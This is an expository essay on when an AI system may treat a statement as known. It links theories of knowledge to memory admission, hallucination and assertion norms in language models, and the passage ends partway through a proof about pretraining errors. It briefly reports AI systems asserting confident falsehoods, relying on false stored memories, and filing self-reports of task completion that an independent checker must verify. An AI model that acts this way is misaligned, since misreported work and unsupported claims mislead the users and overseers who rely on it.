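# When an AI System May Treat a Statement as Known

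## What does it mean for an AI system to treat a statement as known?

Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, are now part of assistants and agents that answer questions, operate other software and keep notes between sessions. In all of this work, the system relies on statements it does not stop to check. For example, a travel assistant that books a hotel for 14 March relies on the statement that the traveller arrives that day. Philosophers who study knowledge have long asked when anyone may rely on a statement in this way. People who build memory for AI agents now face the same question, because they must decide which statements to store and what later tasks may do with them.

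A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, whatever words express it. For example, "the flight leaves on 14 March" and "departure 14/3" express the same claim. A system *treats a claim as known* when it uses the claim as a premise without checking it again, but can still withdraw it. This definition concerns only the system's conduct. The system asserts the claim without qualification, reasons from it to further claims, acts on it (for example, by paying for the hotel) and keeps it for later.

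Assertion is the easiest of these to observe. A speaker who moves from a flat statement to "I think so" or "probably" has normally retreated to a weaker claim, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out. Alglave and Cousot (2026) approach assertion from the listener's side in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a formal account of when AI systems may rely on messages. On their account, to assert a claim is to ask a user or another component to rely on it. A system that leaves out "probably" invites that reliance even if it has weak grounds for the claim.

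A system can engage in some of the four kinds of conduct without the others, and some designs separate them on purpose. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *5W1H+Which*, an as yet untested proposal for indexing documents, distinguish whether a user may retrieve a record, whether a system may reason from it and whether the system may act. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), in which developers describe their own memory system, gives an example already in operation of software that stores a claim without treating it as known. When an agent reports that it has finished its task, the software records the report in a ledger but does not use it to decide when to stop. A separate checker that the agent cannot edit decides whether the work is complete.

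Treating a statement as known is close to what philosophers call acceptance. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes acceptance as taking a proposition as a premise in practical reasoning and action, which a person can do without believing it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent even though the evidence has convinced her otherwise. Acceptance suits machines better than belief does, because we can often check in a log whether a program used a premise, but not whether it believes anything. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that a person may reasonably accept a proposition in one context and not in another. The lawyer accepts her premise for professional reasons, but a system that others depend on needs grounds that bear on whether the claim is true. One of the rules for premises discussed in *Epistemic norms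 of assertion and action* requires a reasoner to at least believe the premise, which is enough to exclude a mere guess.

### Where a claim can sit

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training shapes those probabilities by adjusting the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers inside it, first on large collections of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Chang and Chang (2026), who propose the *TRACE* format for recording a system's reasoning, note that this procedure alone does not distinguish a continuation supported by evidence from one that is merely likely.

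A claim the system uses may be in the model's weights, in the model's input text, or in a *knowledge store*, meaning the database, document collection or agent memory where the system keeps claims for later use.

Nobody can read a claim directly from a model's weights, so researchers usually test what it knows by asking questions. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts a model as mastering a piece of knowledge if it correctly supplies the missing part of a sentence. But a model can complete one sentence correctly and fail on another with the same meaning, as *Defining Knowledge* (2024) recounts. Chang and Chang grant that researchers have found structures resembling models of the world in trained networks, but these structures are not written as claims with supporting grounds that a checker could examine. To correct a claim in the weights, engineers have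 to change the numbers, by further training or a targeted edit, and then question the model again in several wordings.

The text in front of the model, its context, includes instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and results from other software. An engineer who has the log can read all of this text and correct it by adding or removing lines, but the change affects only the calls that include it. Context can also become outdated while its text stays the same. In a recurring example from Alglave and Cousot, an agent helps a woman renew her passport, checks her draft and notes that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The note remains in the context and is still true of the old draft, but it is no longer a reason to submit the new one. Her edit is a *defeater*, information that removes or weakens the grounds for a claim.

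An engineer can read each record in a knowledge store individually, and correct or delete it without changing the rest. Both corrections and mistakes persist. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, warn that once information is in an agent's memory, the agent may use it as established fact in later tasks without ever going back to the conversation it came from.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily a model treats a stored claim as known. Teams of six agents wrote to a shared store, and another model then answered questions using only that store. When the model saw a single false claim there and no true one beside it, it asserted the false claim in 97 to 99% of 553 trials, across four model families that included Claude Opus 5. When the store had admitted nothing, the model *abstained*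 (declined to answer instead of guessing) in all 1,551 trials. Being in the store was therefore almost enough for the model to treat a claim as known, though the experiment doesn't show how the model would behave if it could also use a search engine.

### Fluent, plausible, admissible, known

A statement is *fluent* if it is well formed and reads naturally, whether or not it is true. It is *plausible* if it is the kind of thing one would expect to be said or to be true, before checking the evidence for that particular claim. "The morning flight to Lisbon leaves at 7.40" is both fluent and plausible, even before anyone checks a timetable.

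Logicians sometimes give plausibility a stricter sense. In *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026), a fact is always true and a plausible statement is true more often than not. Two plausible statements can therefore imply an implausible one. In a fair draw with three tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" and "ticket 2 will lose" are each plausible, but together they imply "ticket 3 will win", which is false two times in three. For this reason, the paper requires that a method for proving plausible statements not join any two of them automatically. A system that treats plausible statements as known joins them whenever it draws a conclusion from two at once.

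To *admit* a claim is to allow the system to rely on it. An *admissible* claim has passed the stated tests for a given use at a given time, though it may still be false. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) gives an example that shows why the definition includes the use and the time. A traveller's assistant has stored "Departure is March 7" and later receives a message that the original flight on 14 March is going ahead after all. The new date *supersedes* the old one, which means that the new date becomes current and the old one is kept as a record of the past. The old record is now inadmissible for answering "when do I leave?", but the assistant needs it to answer "how did my plans change?" *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) handles this in two steps. The first describes each memory by whom it concerns, how certain it is and what period it covers. The second applies a separate,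 fixed policy to determine which memories the system may use for the present question.

Liu and colleagues allow a piece of content to serve as a premise for a given query only if it passes seven checks. These cover the evidence, the interpretation of the content in the system's vocabulary, the rule that would use it and the user's authorisation. They also test whether the system had the information by the query's cut-off date, whether the claim holds for the period in question and whether the context fits. Each check returns pass, fail or unknown. An unknown on any required check keeps the content out of formal reasoning, although an authorised user may still look it up. The system cannot check directly whether the content is true, so it relies on these tests instead.

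The word *admissible* has a weaker meaning in court. When a judge rules testimony admissible, the court may consider it, but it is not yet proof of anything. The other side may present admissible testimony to the contrary, and the jury may disbelieve both witnesses. A claim admitted to an AI system can go further and serve as a premise. In both cases, however, a procedure determines what is admitted, and an admitted claim may still be false.

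Philosophers dispute what knowledge requires, but on nearly every account a statement must be true to be known. If a system admits a claim that proves false, it never knew that claim, although admitting it may have been the right decision on the evidence at the time. AI researchers often use the word more loosely. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with "instrumental" knowledge, meaning certain abilities, and ask how much it includes of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. *Defining Knowledge* surveyed philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions. An engineer can specify and test the conditions for treating a claim as known without first settling that dispute.

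### What a source says and what is so

"This document says X" and "X" are different claims, and the first is usually much easier to establish. A *source assertion* is the fact that a source says something, whether or not it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that an index store the two claims under different predicates, so that a rule with X as a premise cannot run on "the document asserts X".

Confusion between provenance and support is hardest to notice when the source is genuine. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and the steps it passed through. *Support* is evidence that makes a claim more likely to be true and that someone can point to. Another paper titled *TRACE* (2026), on memory in teams of agents, gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that the system can still trace to its source after someone has cancelled the booking. The confirmation's provenance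 is intact, but the traveller no longer has a room. A source assertion may supply support, but how much depends on the source and on what has happened since.

The *valid time* of a claim is the period during which it is true of the world, and its *record time* is the period during which the system held it. In an invented example from Liu and colleagues, a computer service moves to the cloud on 3 January, and the verified record of the move reaches the index on 5 January. On 4 January the claim "the service runs in the cloud" is already true, but the system cannot yet treat the claim as known because its only evidence is a plan. Once the record is indexed, the system can treat the claim as known and correctly state where the service was running on 4 January.

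### Two ways to be wrong

A system makes a *false admission* when it admits a claim it should have kept out, and a *false rejection* when it keeps out a claim it should have admitted. In the flight case, the assistant makes a false admission if it goes on relying on 7 March as the current date, and the traveller arrives at the airport a week early. It makes a false rejection if it discards the message about 14 March because no airline document accompanies it. The assistant then has no current date to give, and the traveller may miss the flight.

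Liu and Zhao measured both harms by giving three models the same task with a correct memory, a distorted one or none. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing a valid memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. The second result was almost inevitable because those questions required the missing information, and the tests don't measure how often either error occurs in ordinary use. But the results are evidence against the idea that a system is always safe when it leaves information out.

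Researchers count errors differently. Liu and Zhao count an error when a system accepts a memory that the earlier conversation did not support. In their live trials, Li and colleagues count the false claims that the system accepted. A memory that is true but unsupported is therefore an error for Liu and Zhao but not for Li and colleagues.

A store can avoid all false admissions by admitting nothing, or all false rejections by admitting everything. Li and colleagues use these two policies as the end points of their comparison. The possible decisions across their gates are to admit a claim to the shared store, ask for more evidence, leave the claim private to the agent that produced it, or abstain. A gate that uses degrees of confidence also needs them to be *calibrated*, so that about 80% of the claims it holds at 80% confidence are true. A language model's stated confidence is not necessarily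 calibrated, and Liu and colleagues would use it only for ranking until someone has validated it.

### The clinic case

One invented case will serve for every test from here on. A clinic uses an assistant built on a language model, and a clinician wants to prescribe an antibiotic. The claim at issue is "this patient can safely take penicillin". The assistant has four things to go on:

- a note from 2009 in the patient's record, of a rash after amoxicillin, which is an antibiotic of the penicillin family;
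- the result of a penicillin allergy test from 2024, also in the record, which was negative;
- the patient's remark, made in the present conversation, that penicillin has never been a problem;
- the model's own guess, which comes from its weights and is yes.

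## What do theories of knowledge require, and which requirements can a system check?

Suppose the clinic assistant correctly answers that the patient can safely take penicillin. The assistant may still not have known this, since it could have guessed. Philosophers have tried to identify what knowledge requires besides truth, looking for conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. According to *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no set of conditions has won wide acceptance. The proposals are still useful to engineers, because each describes a way a true answer can fall short of knowledge, and a program can check for some of these failings while it runs.

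### Justified true belief

Most discussions start from three conditions. A person knows a claim if the claim is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. Philosophers often call this the traditional analysis, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it was mainly the view's twentieth-century critics who set it out this way.

The truth condition requires a statement to be true, whether or not anyone can find out. If someone flips a coin and nobody ever looks at it, "it landed heads" may still be true. A program cannot check truth directly. It can compare a claim with a record or a sensor reading, but then it relies on the record or sensor being right. The clinic assistant can read the negative allergy test from 2024, but it cannot directly observe how the patient's body would react to penicillin today.

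The belief condition requires a person to have settled the question, not just to have high confidence in the answer. An engineer can observe only whether a program accepts a claim. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that knowledge does not need belief. In his example, Albert takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing when he answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He gets most of the other questions right too, so he evidently learned the history once and remembered it. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that Albert does believe it tacitly, and others that an answer he has so little confidence in is not knowledge. Researchers who test a language model by asking it questions are in the position of Albert's examiner. A long run of correct answers shows that the model retained something from training, but not that it can tell those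 answers from its guesses.

The justification requirement is meant to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Keith Lehrer, who holds that someone who accepts a claim without evidence and turns out to be right still does not know it. In the clinic, the model's own guess therefore does not count as knowledge if nothing else supports it.

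A person can also have good evidence and ignore it. The Stanford article describes Ingrid, who disregards excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but comes to believe it anyway because a black cat crosses the street. She has good reason for her belief but does not hold it for that reason. Similarly, the clinic assistant may have the test result in its context while its "yes" comes from a tendency in its weights. The log shows that the result was available, but not whether it affected the answer. An engineer can test this by running the assistant again with the result removed or reversed. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the result.

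Philosophers disagree about whether believers must have access to what justifies their beliefs. Internalists such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that justification depends only on the believer's own evidence. Externalists allow it to depend on outside facts, such as how often the believer's method gives true results. A system can check an internalist condition more easily, because the evidence is in its records. But good evidence can support a false claim, so a system that checks only its own evidence will sometimes accept false ones.

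### Gettier's objection

Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief and still not know. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, having picked Barcelona at random. In fact Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by accident. Bertrand Russell had earlier given the simpler case of someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

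An AI system can easily end up in Russell's position. Suppose a travel assistant looks up a ferry fare and finds a 2023 page on the ferry company's website that lists it as 12 euros. The company raised the fare to 15 euros in 2024 and lowered it to 12 again in 2026, but never took down the old page. The assistant reports 12 euros. The answer is correct and comes from the company's own website, but the assistant would have given the same answer in 2025, when the fare was 15 euros.

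One early repair adds a fourth condition, that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This excludes Smith's belief, which he inferred from the false claim about the Ford. It may also exclude the ferry case, where the assistant relies on the false premise that the page is current. A checker can test that premise against the date on the page only if someone has made the program state it, and such assumptions usually stay implicit.

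The repair fails in cases that involve no false premise. In a well-known case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry drives through a county full of barn facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. He did not infer this from anything false, yet most people who consider the case judge that he was lucky. A search engine could put an assistant in Henry's position by returning the one genuine page among dozens of convincing forgeries. Examining that page more closely would reveal nothing wrong, because the problem lies with the other pages the assistant could have found. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any solution has succeeded.

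### Reliable processes

According to a simple version of reliabilism, a person knows a true claim if her belief in it came from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, even if she can't give reasons for the belief. Fred Dretske thought that not requiring reasons was an advantage because it makes better sense of knowledge in animals, and the same feature makes the view attractive for machines.

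It also gives engineers something to measure. They can run a system on questions whose answers they already have and count how often it is right. But they must also decide which process they have measured. Suppose that 98% of the prices on the ferry company's website are correct, but only 60% of those on pages more than two years old. When the assistant reads the fare from the 2023 page, it is using both a page on the company's site and an old page on that site, so either rate could apply. Philosophers call this the generality problem. An engineer can choose the narrower category here because the date is visible, but other categories that nobody has recorded may also matter.

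Even when the success rate is well chosen, a belief can be true by luck. Henry's eyesight is reliable, yet he does not seem to know that he is looking at a barn. The rate also describes a group of cases, so the clinic can't use it to tell whether this patient is one of the exceptions.

### Safety

Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999 that knowledge requires *safety*. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it, so that she could not easily have been wrong. The ferry assistant's belief is unsafe, because the company could easily have waited another month before lowering the fare, and the assistant would then have reported the same figure and been wrong.

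Safety replaced an older proposal by Robert Nozick, *sensitivity*, which requires that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. Most epistemologists have given up sensitivity because it implies that George knows he has hands but does not know that he isn't a handless victim of a demon, which is hard to accept. He fails to know the second claim because, if a demon were deceiving him about having hands, he would still believe that no demon was doing so. Safety avoids this result as long as George could not easily have been deceived by a demon.

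Engineers can test some alternatives by rewording the question, removing a document or running the model again with different random choices. If the answer changes, it was fragile in that respect. If it doesn't, the belief may still be unsafe, because safety depends on situations in the world, not on variations in the prompt. The ferry assistant might report 12 euros under every rewording, but it would also have reported 12 euros the whole time the fare was 15.

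Philosophers also haven't settled which situations count as nearby. Juan Comesaña describes a party where Judy gives every guest correct directions, but has instructions to move the party if she sees Michael. One guest nearly comes dressed as Michael, which would have led Judy to move the party and made his directions false. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is even though he could easily have been wrong. A defender of safety can answer that the situation in which he wears the costume is not near enough to count. For a deployed system, somebody has to decide in advance which situations count. The clinic might require the assistant to rule out that the test result belongs to a different patient with the same name, but not that someone forged it.

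Alglave and Cousot prove a limit on what such a decision can achieve. Designers supply a set of possible situations and specify what the system can observe. A guard is *sound*, in their sense, if it accepts a proposed step only when that step would be acceptable in every situation that matches the observations. It can accept every acceptable step only if no two situations look the same to the system but require opposite decisions. In the ferry example, the 2023 page looks the same whether the current fare is 12 or 15 euros. With only the page to go on, a sound guard must refuse the claim in both situations, including the one where it is true. The system could tell the two situations apart if it could query the live booking service. The guarantee covers only the situations that the designers listed, so a guard can still accept a false claim in a situation they left out.

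### Defeaters

Another way to repair the three conditions is to require that there be no truth that would take away the person's justification if she learned it. "The company has changed its fares since 2023" is such a truth in the ferry case, and "most of the barns here are facades" is one in Henry's case.

The condition is too strict, because some truths are misleading. Suppose a traveller has just read the correct fare on the booking page when, out of her hearing, a ticket clerk mistakenly tells a colleague that today's fare is 20 euros. It is true that the clerk said this, and if the traveller had overheard it, she would have had reason to doubt the fare she read. Yet it seems wrong that a mistaken remark she never heard could deprive her of knowledge. Philosophers have tried to exclude misleading defeaters, but a program has the more basic problem that it cannot search all truths. It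 can search only its own store and any other sources it can access.

Alglave and Cousot therefore use a weaker condition. The messages in the system's context must support the claim, and the system must not be able to derive the opposite from them. The significance of finding no contrary evidence depends on where the system looked. If the patient had a severe reaction to penicillin last month at another hospital whose records are not connected to the clinic's, the assistant would find nothing against its claim however carefully it searched.

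### Williamson and the limits of checking

Timothy Williamson rejects the attempt to analyse knowledge into components. He compares knowledge to the colour red. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what to add to "coloured" to get "red" without mentioning red again. Similarly, he argues, knowing entails believing truly, but it does not follow that knowledge is true belief plus something else. He accepts that knowledge requires safety, but in a passage that the Stanford article quotes, he says that one may have to decide whether someone knows before deciding whether the belief was safe. If he is right, engineers cannot write a function that takes the results of independent checks and returns "known", though the checks can still provide evidence about whether a system knows.

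Disagreeing with Williamson changes little in practice, because a system's checks work on documents, logs and model outputs, which could all be the same even if the claim were false. No internal test can therefore certify that a claim is true. The system has to use proxies, which are properties it can inspect that usually go with truth.

How much we can learn from a proxy also depends on the claims it is applied to. Suppose a test passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If 90% of the incoming claims are true, about 98% of those that pass will be true. If only half are true, the figure falls to about 83%, although the test has not changed. An engineer who measures a test on well-edited reference articles and then applies it to users' casual remarks may get a much worse result than she expects.

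Alglave and Cousot build this limitation into their definitions. They separate the accepted facts and rules of a domain, such as the current rules for renewing a passport, from what the system's sources imply and what the current context implies. A claim counts as reliable only if the system asserts it, all three support it, and a source supports that specific claim. The application's developers must supply the domain facts, and the method does not verify them, so no later check would catch an error in the passport rules.

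### Five definitions for language models

*Defining Knowledge*, by Constanza Fierro and colleagues, adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The least demanding counts a true belief as knowledge if it fits with the model's other beliefs. The next is justified true belief. The third follows Williamson in treating knowledge as a state of its own kind. The fourth requires the belief to come from intellectual virtue, and the fifth depends on whether the belief leads to successful predictions.

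These definitions call for different tests. To test for a coherent true belief, a researcher can ask about the claim in several wordings and about its consequences. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia should also deny that Sydney is the capital. To test for justified true belief, she also needs the grounds for the answer. She can ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced it. For Williamson's account, she would have to find something inside the network that distinguishes what the model knows from what it merely outputs. To test for predictive success, she only has to observe how well the model performs when it uses the claim.

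The paper's survey of about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists also asked whether language models can really know anything. Some of the disagreement between the two fields over definitions may come from an ambiguity in the everyday word "know". John Hawthorne points out that a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want the number who would answer "Vienna". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this lightweight knowledge. AI researchers use the word in this sense when they count a model as knowing a fact if it completes a sentence correctly. The count is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the model has grounds for what it outputs.

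### Does the model know, or only the wider system?

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can itself know things. *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* argues that language models are capable of a form of knowledge, though perhaps not of justified true belief. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that they know things as people do, because they have no beliefs or intentions. Robin Hill, writing for Communications of the ACM, says that a database may hold a "belief" in the sense of a stored proposition, but that a chatbot does not keep track of information about the world in this way. We can at least learn from a chatbot's answer what many people say on the topic. The answer is therefore evidence of a source assertion, although the source is an undated collection of statements by unnamed people.

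People can also gain knowledge from a device that has none. For example, a nurse can learn a patient's temperature from a thermometer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that the outputs have no meaning because models lack the intentions that meaning requires, but it allows that people can still acquire knowledge from them. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) examines how justification is spread across groups of people. A clinician who trusts an allergy test, for instance, usually relies on laboratories and colleagues whose work she has not checked.

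Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed the most detailed account of how a person can know something from a computer's output. Their theory, *computational reliabilism*, holds that someone is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computational process. They proposed it because nobody can check every step of a complex program. For example, hundreds of developers may have contributed to the components of a single robot. If users had to understand each step before trusting a result, they would have to reject many systems that work well.

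Durán and Formanek name four places to look for evidence of reliability:

- methods of verification and validation, which test whether the program meets its specification and whether its results fit the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

An engineer can collect all of this without inspecting the model's internals. Durán and Formanek also expect users to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, whereas a pure reliabilist would grant knowledge even if nobody had any idea that it was.

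Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the theory assesses the reliability of the program, when a person's belief also depends on how she interprets the output. They give the example of a robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who has seen the software fail will be more cautious. Both see the same output, but the operator's way of forming beliefs may be unreliable while the developer's is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt therefore distinguish the reliability of the computer from that of the human and computer together. Durán himself wrote in 2025 that the relevant process is broader than the algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt complain that he does not work out the consequences.

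The objection seems right for the clinic, because testing the assistant on its own would not show whether clinicians notice the qualifications in its answers. It has less force where no person reads the output, as when one program passes a claim to another. Schmidt and Blatt accept that it might make sense to assess a fully automated machine by itself. But the next program can also misuse a correct output, for example by dropping a date, so the test should cover the whole path from source to action.

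They also object that computational reliabilism does not say how high the success rate must be, which they argue depends partly on the moral stakes. They raise the problem of adversarial attacks as well, citing Pawlowski and Barman. A good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a system will perform once someone tries to deceive it, so testing has to continue after the system is in service.

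### Can a machine assert anything?

*The Polite Liar* proposes judging a model's output as a knowledge claim without assuming that any mental state lies behind it, which lets someone deciding what a system may rely on set aside the question of machine belief. If a model tells a customer that her package arrives on Tuesday but has had no access to tracking data, the assertion has no justification. An engineer can establish this by checking the log to see whether the model queried the tracking service.

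Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present language models cannot make assertions. In the central cases of assertion, a speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with the listener. Cooperation requires a kind of respect, which Almotahari defines as a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. We owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us in a shared activity. Almotahari argues that we do not owe it to language models, so they cannot be showing it to us and are therefore neither cooperating nor making assertions.

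Defenders of machine assertion can reply that respect makes no difference to how the listener learns. Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the gate number either way. Almotahari answers that they may learn it in different ways. A person can inform us by giving her word, whereas we may learn from a model as we read the time off a reliable clock.

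If models are like clocks, a listener has no reason to believe an output merely because the model produced it. She needs evidence that such outputs usually match the facts, just as she needs some reason to think the clock is running. Almotahari's conclusion therefore does not change the engineer's task, because the engineer has to examine the model's record and its grounds whether or not its outputs are assertions.

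### Norms of assertion and Moore's paradox

Philosophers have proposed several rules for when a speaker may assert a claim. The *knowledge norm* permits her to assert only what she knows. Jennifer Lackey's alternative permits an assertion if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. The two rules differ over a well-supported claim that turns out to be false. If the clinic's laboratory had mixed up two samples without anyone noticing, an assistant that reported the patient's negative result would break the knowledge norm but could satisfy the analogue of Lackey's. While the system is running, an engineer can enforce only a rule like Lackey's, because the knowledge norm also depends on whether the claim is true. She can still use the knowledge norm afterwards, once the facts are known, to count how often the system went wrong.

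A still weaker rule, the *belief norm*, is that speakers should assert only what they believe. A puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942 is evidence that assertion involves belief. It would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. The sentence is not absurd if she is only reading it aloud from a worksheet.

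Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models understand this. The twelve models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. For each of 200 claims, they wrote a sentence of Moore's form, an ordinary sentence ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). They asked the models whether a speaker named Robin made sense in sincerely saying each sentence. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, then Moore's sentences, then the contradictions, the same order in which people rank them.

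The models generally accepted paraphrases of Moore's sentence no more often than the original, so they were not just reacting to a familiar string of words. When Robin was reading the claim aloud in class and adding a comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and by 40 points with it off. The same change of setting raised acceptance of the ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

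The researchers then asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about what a speaker would say. They used a standard model of conversation in which a listener works backwards from an utterance to the speaker's situation:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here L(s | u) is the probability, according to the listener, that the speaker is in situation s after saying utterance u. It is proportional to P(s), the probability of that situation before the listener hears u, multiplied by S(u | s), the probability that a speaker in that situation says u. So a listener who hears a sentence should rule out any situation in which the speaker would never say it. Zheng and colleagues asked each language model separately what Robin would say in each of twelve situations, and which situations she might be in when she said each sentence. They then compared the two sets of answers.

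In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but believes the opposite. For example, she has inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe, but is convinced that it will give way. The justification norm, under which she should assert only what her evidence justifies, would let her say that it is safe. Nearly all the models' answers instead allowed her to say that it was *not* safe. The belief norm best fitted the answers from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models, while the belief and justification norms fitted equally well for the K2 models with reasoning on.

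But most of the models did not apply the same rule when they played the listener. They often accepted that Robin might have said Moore's sentence in situations where, according to their own earlier answers, she would not have. This happened in 2 to 34% of such situations with reasoning off, depending on the model family, and in 27 to 58% with reasoning on. In their written reasoning, the models often cited a known rule about the paradox, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, that all the sentences were English templates, and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

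*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark by Suzgun and colleagues that found a related weakness. When a user's belief was false, models often failed to acknowledge that the user held it, and corrected the claim even though the question was only whether the user believed it. An assistant that makes this mistake could fail to distinguish "the patient believes penicillin has never been a problem" from "penicillin has never been a problem".

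In the Moore experiments, most of the models tested expected an imaginary speaker to assert what they believe even when the evidence contradicts it. Because the speaker was imaginary, this does not show that models assert things against their own evidence. It is still a reason not to leave the standard for assertion to the model's judgement, since a clinician who reads "this patient can safely take penicillin" will probably assume that there is evidence for it. If the clinic wants its assistant to assert only what the record supports, it should state that rule and have a separate program compare each assertion with the record.

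## Why is a fluent and plausible statement not yet a supported one?

The clinic needs to compare its assistant's assertions with the record because the sentences a language model is most likely to produce are not always the ones most likely to be true. The two often coincide, which is why people find the models useful, but they diverge on specific, little-known facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in November 2025 in which three chatbots were asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

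### The probability of a sentence and the probability that it is true

A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The tokens in order are w₁ to wₙ, and each factor is the probability of one token given those before it. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. Adding words to a true sentence therefore lowers its probability, and replacing a common word with a rare synonym usually does too.

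Suppose a user asks when a town's footbridge opened. It opened in 1932, but a popular website gives 1934. The model might give its possible answers these probabilities:

| Answer | True? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1934." | no | 0.30 |
| "It opened in 1932." | yes | 0.20 |
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | yes | 0.15 |
| "The footbridge dates from 1932." | yes | 0.10 |
| all answers with other dates | no | 0.25 |

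The most probable sentence is false. An engineer can get a better answer by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that make the same claim, which gives 0.45 for 1932 and 0.30 for 1934. But 0.45 only measures how often the model would answer 1932 if the user asked many times. If ten more websites copied the mistake and a later model trained on them, its probability for 1934 might rise to 0.80, even though the bridge opened in 1932. A plaque from the opening ceremony is better evidence, because it would probably bear a different date if the bridge had opened in a different year.

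### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues (2025 preprint, later published in *Nature*) show that a model's errors can be unavoidable even if its training text contains none. Their result concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, which uses large collections of text.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. They then imagine a test in which someone labels texts as valid or not. Half the texts come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

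Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's performance on the test limits how well it can generate text:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts it rates above 1/|E| each and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave these texts too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by scaling their probabilities all down or up.

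The proof considers the two ways to fail the test. First, the model may label a false text valid because it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates this one more than twice as often as it appears in the test. Second, the model may label a valid text an error because it gives that text too low a probability. If δ is small, the model's low-probability texts must have about the same total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid texts among them each get at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors must make up the rest. In this sense, generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

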